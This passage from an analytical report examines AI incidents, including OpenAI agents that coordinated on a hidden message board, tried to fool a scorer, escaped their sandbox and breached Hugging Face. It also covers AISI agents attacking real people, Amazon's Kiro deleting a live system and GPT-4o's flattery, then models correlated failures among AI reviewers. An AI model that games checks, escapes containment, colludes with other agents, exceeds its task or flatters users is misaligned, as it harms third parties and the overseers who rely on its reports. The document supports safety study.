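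According to METR, the agents' attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many people assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it.

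In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could already have passed by submitting the flags they had, so the attack did not improve their scores. If OpenAI had told them how it scored the test, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. But they would then have passed impossible tasks by cheating, and OpenAI might have overestimated what its models could do. Keeping the scoring rule secret probably contributed to the attack, but revealing it would be a poor remedy.

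METR's account of the motive also makes removing published solutions from the internet look less useful, because this would have had little effect on agents that could already generate the flags. OpenAI emphasises in its technical report that agents looked for solutions online, but agrees in its blog post that most of them already had the correct flag.

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had left out several of its product safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the harness and system prompt from its products can reduce that rate more than 100-fold.

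If the same reduction had applied to each agent in the attack, about seven would have taken part instead of 700. Seven agents might well have failed, because the attack depended on agents sharing discoveries. But a single agent started the main board, and a single agent found the login details that led to access to Hugging Face. The production harness would therefore have made the attack much less likely, and less severe if it had happened, but not impossible.

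The 100-fold figure is also uncertain. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says that the tendency "can" fall this far, which leaves open how far it usually falls. The technical report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. OpenAI could not simply have added every production safeguard to the test, because the test would then no longer have measured the model's full ability.

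The shared package service is a clearer cause. Agents used it to exchange messages and as their main route to the internet, so a sandbox that blocked access to it would have prevented this attack, whatever habits the models had learned. Some of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have fixed those in advance. But agents had already misused the service in May, which was reason enough to limit what they could reach through it. OpenAI has since removed it from the research environment.

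OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be slightly generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident. More importantly, an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the message board and let the test continue.

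### Warnings that did not reach the right people

When the package service failed in early July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They had the known flaws repaired and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

If these leaders had kept the tests suspended, the attack could not have happened that week. They might not have done so even if they had known about the board, since the responders in June knew about it and saw no need to stop. OpenAI needed people both to pass the information on and to recognise that messages between supposedly isolated agents were a serious breach.

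The June decision could be an operator failure, because the people supervising the system had a chance to stop it. But agents also continued to use the board after the May sighting, so staff failed to stop them at least twice. That repetition is evidence of an organisational failure rather than an individual's lapse. OpenAI's remedies also suggest an organisational failure. It is writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

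The delay may also have changed the models. According to OpenAI, the research model whose agents set up the July board had been in training while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. An organisational failure in May may therefore have contributed to a model failure in July. A model in training can learn from a fault that nobody repairs, whereas Tandem's customers could leave a known bug in place for months without making their discs more likely to fail.

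### Operational failure or misalignment?

Readers of the same report disagree about what kind of failure it describes. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises the missed warnings and the gaps in monitoring and governance. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues what its developers intend.

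Good evidence supports the operational view. Staff had about six weeks' warning, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face without weaknesses in the sandbox, and the models reportedly behaved much better with the production harness. OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

However, that combination was only partly bad luck. An agent with an impossible task kept working for longer, which made it more likely to find the board and read the messages there. Any test that combines very hard tasks with a very large allowance of reasoning will tend to produce the same combination.

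The best evidence for misalignment is the agents' own written reasoning. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI's blog post describes an agent that held back because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Other agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so the set-up did not make the attack inevitable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not confined to one company's procedures.

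Either a sound sandbox or models that stopped when they were stuck would have prevented the attack, so both views identify a real cause. Because the attack required both failures, the disagreement matters less for assigning blame than for deciding what to do next. A better sandbox would contain any model run inside it, while better alignment would help wherever OpenAI used the model but is much harder to verify. OpenAI is working on both, which seems right.

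### A test with internet access

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident involving its AI agents. The agents did not need to escape to reach the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given them access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI ran seven models through simulated computer networks 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs were not independent failures.

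In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who did not work for AISI, refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Several of AISI's findings resemble OpenAI's. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, which was an integration failure. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. This organisational failure clearly passes the counterfactual test, because agents without internet access could not have contacted anyone.

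AISI's evidence of a model failure is more direct than OpenAI's, though. In some of the runs with unsanctioned actions, the agent had correct instructions and everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so these runs come close to a rerun of the task in the intended set-up. Some doubt remains because nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had assumed that alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agents' reasoning treated their targets as real rather than as part of the exercise.

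AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the activity had begun on 25 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until a week after the attack ended. This comparison makes AISI look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week earlier, which gave people who saw a similar alert good reason to take it seriously.

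### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mainland China lost the use of a tool for tracking their costs while Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working on a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro make changes and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

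Amazon told the Financial Times that the outage was "user error, not AI error" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. In a public reply, it attributed the outage to a misconfigured role, the setting that determines what a user may do, and argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. Employees, by contrast, told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, that nobody had required the usual second approval, and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

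The case closely resembles the invented deletion at the retailer. Amazon's argument establishes that the permissions were a cause, because the deletion would presumably have failed with narrower ones. But the agent's decision may also have been a cause, since the outage required someone or something to choose deletion, and Amazon did not say in its reply who or what did. Kiro may have done as instructed if the engineer asked for a complete rebuild, but if the engineer asked for a small repair, choosing to delete a live system was a model failure.

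The term "user error" is doubtful even for the permissions. Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts, and Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Unless the engineer had set up those permissions, they were an integration failure, like the retailer's credentials. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If that review would have prevented the deletion, the lack of it was an organisational cause. Pressure to use AI may have been another. Employees said Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, though nobody has shown that this target influenced the engineers involved.

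The two sides also disagree about how many outages there were. Employees described an earlier one involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements may be compatible, but someone who read only the public reply would probably conclude that the earlier incident never happened.

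This disagreement will carry over into any count of incidents based on public records. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a public database entry with an AI-generated description, treats the outage as a malfunction of the AI tool. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* opens by saying Amazon believed its AI tools had caused the outages, which is nearly the opposite of what Amazon had said.

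A similar dispute followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. An internal briefing note for a meeting listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that somebody deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

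Amazon nevertheless described the cause of that outage as "unrelated to AI". This is hard to accept under the counterfactual test, because the engineer would probably have done something else without the advice. The outdated wiki was an integration failure like the stale search indexes in Paul and Nandy's collection, and the engineer may have been wrong to rely on it. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have, so the incident had at least one more cause.

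### Outages, degraded answers and flattery

AI companies have published fuller accounts of some ordinary service failures. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly impaired for several hours after engineers installed a new monitoring tool. OpenAI said the tool made every machine in its large clusters send demanding requests to the clusters' control servers, which overwhelmed them. The engineers needed those same servers to remove the tool. This was an integration failure, not a model failure. It fits Hochstein's conjecture well because OpenAI had installed the tool to make its services more reliable.

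In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received noticeably worse answers, a few of which contained stray characters from other languages. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate faults in its infrastructure, though users who saw only the answers would probably have blamed the model. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. The company's routine tests did not clearly reveal the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about.

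The model itself was at fault in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. It did this with the inputs and instructions that its designers intended. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

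The failure was also organisational. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead after its standard evaluations and a trial with users went well, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. If managers had given the testers' impressions more weight, they could have stopped the release without understanding why the model had changed.

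The bad answers from Claude and GPT-4o thus had quite different causes. Only people with access to the companies' internal records could establish this, so it is very hard for anyone else to give an independent account.

### What each cause would cost the investigator

Nearly all of these accounts come from an organisation that ran the system, sold it or depended on the owner's cooperation.

| Account | Position of its author | Causes it emphasises | A more costly conclusion for the author |
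|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | Owns the models and ran the test | Training, hard tasks, missing safeguards, slow escalation | The same fault exists in its products |
| METR on Hugging Face | Outside reviewer with access granted by OpenAI | The agents' behaviour and reasoning | One that discourages companies from inviting reviewers |
| AISI on its own test | Ran the test on other companies' models | The agents' persistence and its own set-up | Its testing is unsafe |
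| Amazon on Kiro | Runs the service and sells the agent | The engineer's permissions | Kiro makes dangerous decisions |

OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that its training had rewarded cheating or that staff had noticed the message board in May, so both findings are probably true. Its 100-fold figure needs more caution, because OpenAI benefits if customers believe its products are safer than the models in the test, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check its claims.

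Amazon had the opposite incentive in the Kiro case. It sells the agent to other companies, and a single engineer's mistake is about the least damaging explanation. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Amazon usually handles routine outages openly. Quinn could not recall the company demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of one. When reporters connected AI with outages, Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks. Amazon may still be right about the permissions, but its response is a reason to want the internal post-mortem before accepting that the agent was incidental. The anonymous employees may have had their own motives, such as resentment of the pressure to use AI. The engineer, whom Elish would see as a convenient person to blame, has given no public account.

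A company that investigates itself can also leave things out without saying anything false. OpenAI's technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and a separate review of how staff responded to the early signs is still under way. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the blog post published the same day says they "should" have, so only the blog post admits that someone ought to have acted.

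In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. This matters for assigning causes, because the agents' behaviour was a plainer model failure if the prompt told them to stay inside the sandbox than if it told them to find the flag by any means.

The outside review provided only some of the missing information. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment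 but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But their questions were about the agents, so they could hardly have found organisational causes. The recall reports on Waymo's cars had the same limitation.

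The safety boards that investigate aircraft and car crashes do not need an invitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the research model behind most of the attack.

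## Probability models and experiments on correlated failures

The attack on Hugging Face needed both a weak sandbox and agents that went beyond their task. Multiplying the separate rates of two such failures shows how often they will coincide only if they are independent, meaning that one is no more likely when the other has occurred. Correlated failures coincide more often than this product, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

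### How failures come to coincide

Suppose the retailer whose agent deleted the shop's database now has two AI reviewers check every command, and blocks any command that either one rejects. A harmful command could still get through if both reviewers approve it.

A common cause acts directly on both reviewers. For example, if they run on the same model, an ambiguous command may mislead both in the same way. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. One reviewer might crash and its work go to the other, which becomes overloaded and starts approving commands without finishing its checks. Influence means that one component changes how another behaves, even if nothing has broken. A reviewer that sees the other's approval may accept the command more readily, much as a message from one agent drew another into the attack on Hugging Face.

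To tell these apart, the retailer can give each reviewer the same commands separately. If they still miss the same commands, the misses have a common cause; otherwise, the reviewers were influencing each other, and keeping them apart solves the problem. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies similar reasoning to people, arguing that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. Most experiments run each program or model on its own, so they measure common causes but not cascades or influence.

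### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β that it shares with the other component and a remainder that occurs independently. If each of two checks misses a proportion p of faults, the probability that both miss a fault is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two checks each miss 1 per cent of faults and share a tenth of those misses. The shared misses account for 0.1 per cent of faults. If the remaining misses are independent, they coincide in 0.9 per cent of 0.9 per cent of faults, or 0.0081 per cent. Both checks therefore miss about one fault in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if all their misses were independent.

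| Each check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if a tenth of misses are shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,920 | 101 |

Correlation matters more as the checks improve, because shared misses fall only in proportion to the improvement, while the chance of separate misses coinciding falls much faster. If each check missed a tenth as often, joint misses would become 100 times rarer for an independent pair but only about 11 times rarer for this pair. Adding a third check with the same shared misses would also help little, reducing the joint rate from one in 925 to about one in 1,000.

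These results assume that β stays at a tenth, but it may change. Suppose engineers cut each check's miss rate from 1 to 0.2 per cent by removing only misses that the two checks don't share. Half of the remaining misses are then shared, so β rises to a half and the pair still misses one fault in 1,000. Removing shared misses instead would have improved the pair much more. Measuring β also takes many planted faults, because a tester who planted 10,000 would expect only about 11 joint misses from the original pair.

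### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The beta-factor model does not explain why programs written by separate teams share failures. Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that they do so because some inputs are hard for every team.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Averaging θ over all the inputs that occur in use gives the ordinary failure rate of a program, μ. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both programs fail on input x is θ(x)². Their joint failure rate is therefore the average of θ², and by the definition of variance this equals

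μ² + Var(θ)

The term μ² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, even programs written by teams that never met will fail together more often than μ².

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard. A new program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, so its failure rate is 0.5 per cent. Two such programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 400. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in 40,000. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

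In this model, correlation matters more as components improve only if the improvement makes some of the hard inputs easy. If better programmers halve the chance of failure on each hard input, joint failures become four times rarer but are still 100 times as common as they would be if failures were independent. If they instead make nine tenths of the hard inputs easy, joint failures become ten times rarer but are 1,000 times as common as they would be if failures were independent. The second case applies to AI developers who fix the widespread problems and leave a few stubborn ones.

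### When different methods help

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different design methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

μ_A × μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independent programs would. Suppose again that each method finds 1 per cent of inputs hard and fails on half of those.

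| Share of hard inputs that both methods find hard | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 400 | 100 times as often |
| Half | 1 in 800 | 50 times as often |
| One in 100 | 1 in 40,000 | Equally often |
| None | Never | Less often |

The methods can share at most one in 100 of their hard inputs if they are to fail together less often than independent methods would, which is difficult to achieve. But the table shows good reason to seek different methods even if the covariance stays positive, since sharing only half of the hard inputs halves the joint failures compared with sharing all of them.

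Ghanem applies the equation to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. One difficulty function describes how often the writer produces a flaw, and the other how often the checker misses it. The covariance cannot be negative if both the writer and the checker get worse as some common difficulty increases. Ghanem expects this to be common in models that share training data, a base model or a developer, because whatever leads one to write a flaw may also lead the other to treat the flaw as normal. Companies with separate management and finances can still license the same model, so their separation is poor evidence of independence.

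Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A checker that misses 30 per cent of the writer's flaws and 10 per cent of the others has a ratio of three, whereas independent failures would give a ratio of one. The ratio could mislead if the writer's remaining flaws were subtler than the planted ones. Testing an unrelated checker on the same two sets of flaws would help show whether they were. Ghanem did not run such an experiment, and calls it a hypothesis that models for writing, defending and attacking software fail together.

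### Programs by people and by coding agents

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with human programmers in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 27 people at two universities wrote programs from the same specification without communicating. The programs had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random tests, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

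Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They combined five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and gave each the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million further tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

The researchers used each program's failure rate to calculate how many inputs would make at least two programs fail if failures were independent. They expected about 115 such inputs and found 429. This ratio understates the dependence because it counts an input once, however many programs fail on it. The ratio also depends heavily on one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests and would have failed on some of the same inputs as others by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, independence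 predicted fewer than three joint failures, but there were 419.

The other two languages also had exactly 419 joint failures each, presumably on the same inputs. Altogether, 121 pairs of programs failed on identical sets of tests, and 81 of these pairs combined two different languages. Changing the language or the agent therefore did little to prevent the main shared mistake.

Even so, voting appeared to help considerably. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each test. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

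Most of that fall came from outvoting the one bad program, which accounted for 218 of the average 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. If 18 programs all failed on the same 419 difficult inputs, groups of three would average 131 failures, which matches the reported result. Without the bad program, the same calculation gives an average of about 136 for groups, so voting would have prevented only about a fifth of failures.

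A longer acceptance test might have removed the bad program with less effort. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 13 per cent chance of passing 200 tests but almost no chance of passing 1,000. However, unlike voting, testing requires a way to know the right answers. Voting also somewhat raised the chance of having no failures, from 56 per cent for single programs to 68 per cent for groups. With hindsight, the best choice was any of the 11 programs by Codex, none of which failed a test.

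### The specification as a common cause

The most common mistake concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a straight line.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity, because the requirement had only one reasonable meaning. Human programmers had also made mistakes in geometry, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that the problem, as well as the programmers' training, makes some inputs hard.

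Another mistake did come from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but under the comparison rule that all the programs had to use, they can give different answers in very close cases. A program that used a different method from the reference program was counted as wrong when their answers differed. Clarifying the specification would remove this kind of failure from every program, whereas adding more programs would only show how many agents preferred each method.

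A plain error in the specification, like the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, would be harder to notice, because the reference program would probably contain the same error. Ghanem argues that people should remain responsible for deciding what the specification ought to require.

### Voting among different models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of programming problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and examined where the rest went wrong.

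On average, a single solution passed every test for its problem 88 per cent of the time. A majority vote raised this to 90 per cent with three solutions and 91 per cent with five. The researchers compared these gains with those expected if the solutions had failed independently.

| Solutions in the vote | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain, all combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Share of the possible gain, all from one model | 27% | 24% |
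| Share of the possible gain, from at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt, but no combination did better than the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97 per cent, while GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 98 per cent alone. Weaker models can outvote one that is right, so a firm should test its best model alone before paying for several.

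The calculation of the possible gain assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. Some were harder than others, so some of the shared failures reflect hard tests rather than anything peculiar to the models. The researchers analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately to reduce this effect. In both groups, models failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the excess was larger on the extreme inputs.

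Their manual inspection of about 650 faulty solutions also suggests a common cause. In one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Counting the tests that two programs both fail may therefore understate how similar their underlying mistakes are.

### Wrong answers that models share

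Multiple-choice tests can measure how often models that fail on the same question also choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues used two public collections of test results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

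Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. This suggests that buyers cannot rely on choosing different suppliers to get independent models.

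Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of agreement that adjusts for the models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. An older measure is the share of the remaining 18 per cent on which two models with that accuracy also match. If their results matched on 91 per cent of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The new measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

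The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions.

They also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for true accuracy. One judge estimated that a smaller model from its own family was right 71 per cent of the time and a more capable model from another developer 67 per cent, but those models had scored 41 and 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. An AI reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks will catch fewer errors than its own accuracy suggests.

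More accurate models can work better in combination than less accurate ones even when their errors are more similar. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time and always fail together leave 5 per cent of questions without a right answer, compared with 16 per cent for two models that are each right 60 per cent of the time and fail independently.

### Wrong answer keys and hard questions

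Flawed answer keys can make the errors of accurate models look correlated. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that give the true answer appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong answer keys, and two models make genuine mistakes independently and at random. If each model knows 60 per cent of the answers, they will give the same answer on about 35 per cent of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. If each knows 95 per cent, that figure rises to about 87 per cent, even though their genuine mistakes are still independent. Neither Kim's measure nor Goel's would by itself distinguish this effect from real convergence, so the rise in similarity with accuracy needs confirmation on questions whose keys people have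 carefully checked.

Models may also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, although Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain much of the trend. Unrelated models may also choose the same wrong option because it is very tempting. Researchers should correct for both effects when testing whether shared training causes shared mistakes. A firm should leave them in when checking whether two models will catch each other's mistakes, because a fault that both miss gets through whatever the reason.

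The finding about accuracy may not apply outside multiple-choice questions. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models, apparently because weaker models made the same simple mistakes, which the stronger ones avoided. In one problem, four of the twelve models produced 209 of the 254 solutions that ran too slowly. Multiple-choice and programming studies also measure different things, since programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, so whether failures are becoming more correlated among frontier models remains uncertain.

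### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved. The correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

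These correlations are less impressive than they look. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, which makes the errors similar. If half of the questions resolved as yes, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors correlated at 0.75.

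All three models overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Averaging their forecasts would not remove most of that bias. Spiro also compares the correlations with values of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters, but this comparison is informative only if that research used the same calculation on similar questions.

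### Predicting which models will fail together

A firm choosing a second model as a reviewer may want to predict shared failures without a large test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this by compressing text. A file compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If compressing two models' answers together saves much more space than compressing them separately, the answers have patterns in common. The researchers removed the part of this similarity that remained after they scrambled the order of the characters.

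Researchers calculated the distance between each pair of 38 models from their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. To correct for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect from each pair on each question. This also reduces the effect of errors in the answer keys, because the other models would tend to agree on those questions too.

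Pairs of models whose answers differed more shared fewer failures. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between how much two models' answers differed and how often they failed together averaged −0.22 (95 per cent interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but the intervals for individual sets excluded zero on only four. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the fifth of pairs whose answers differed most as among the fifth whose answers differed least.

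A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to choose a reviewer for an important task, and it does not show that making models more distant would reduce their shared failures. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing on their own, so a firm that picks two models because their answers sound different may get little extra protection. If it has the resources, the firm should test both models on a sample of its own work with known faults and count the faults that both miss.

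### Random and systematic errors

Voting among several runs of one model works only if the errors are sufficiently random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into squared bias and variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to choose a particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to choose inconsistently. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

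If a right answer to a two-option question scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the bias is the gap between 1 and the model's average score. The variance measures how much the model's score changes between runs.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 70% | 30% |
| Squared bias | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Share of error from variance | 70% | 30% |
| Right after a vote of five runs | 84% | 16% |

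Voting makes the model right more often on question A and wrong more often on question B. Across the two questions, it is right half the time with or without voting. Voting reduces errors overall only if the model faces more questions like A than like B. Voting also makes the model's answers to question B more consistent, so an engineer who took agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would become more confident in a wrong answer.

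Whether an error is random depends on what changes between attempts. Rerunning a model changes only the random variation in its output. Using another company's model may also change the training data and the method, so a systematic error in one model can look random across several. The models may still all make the same mistake if they follow the same faulty specification.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a mathematical study of training, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) make a similar distinction between errors caused by the training algorithm's random choices, which retraining on the same data can correct, and errors caused by the data. If a group makes up one in 10,000 people and a developer draws 10,000 people at random for the training data, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample includes nobody from the group. Every model trained on that sample may then fail for the group's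 members. Training more models on the same sample would not help, but drawing about 46,000 people would reduce the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent.

It is unclear which kind of error will dominate as models improve. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that, in an artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew. If deployed models behaved the same way, their remaining errors would become more scattered, and voting would remove more of them. Kim and colleagues, however, found that more accurate models choose the same wrong answers more often. Wrong answer keys might explain part of the conflict, and results from an artificial environment may not apply to multiple-choice questions.

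### Do alignment methods fail together?

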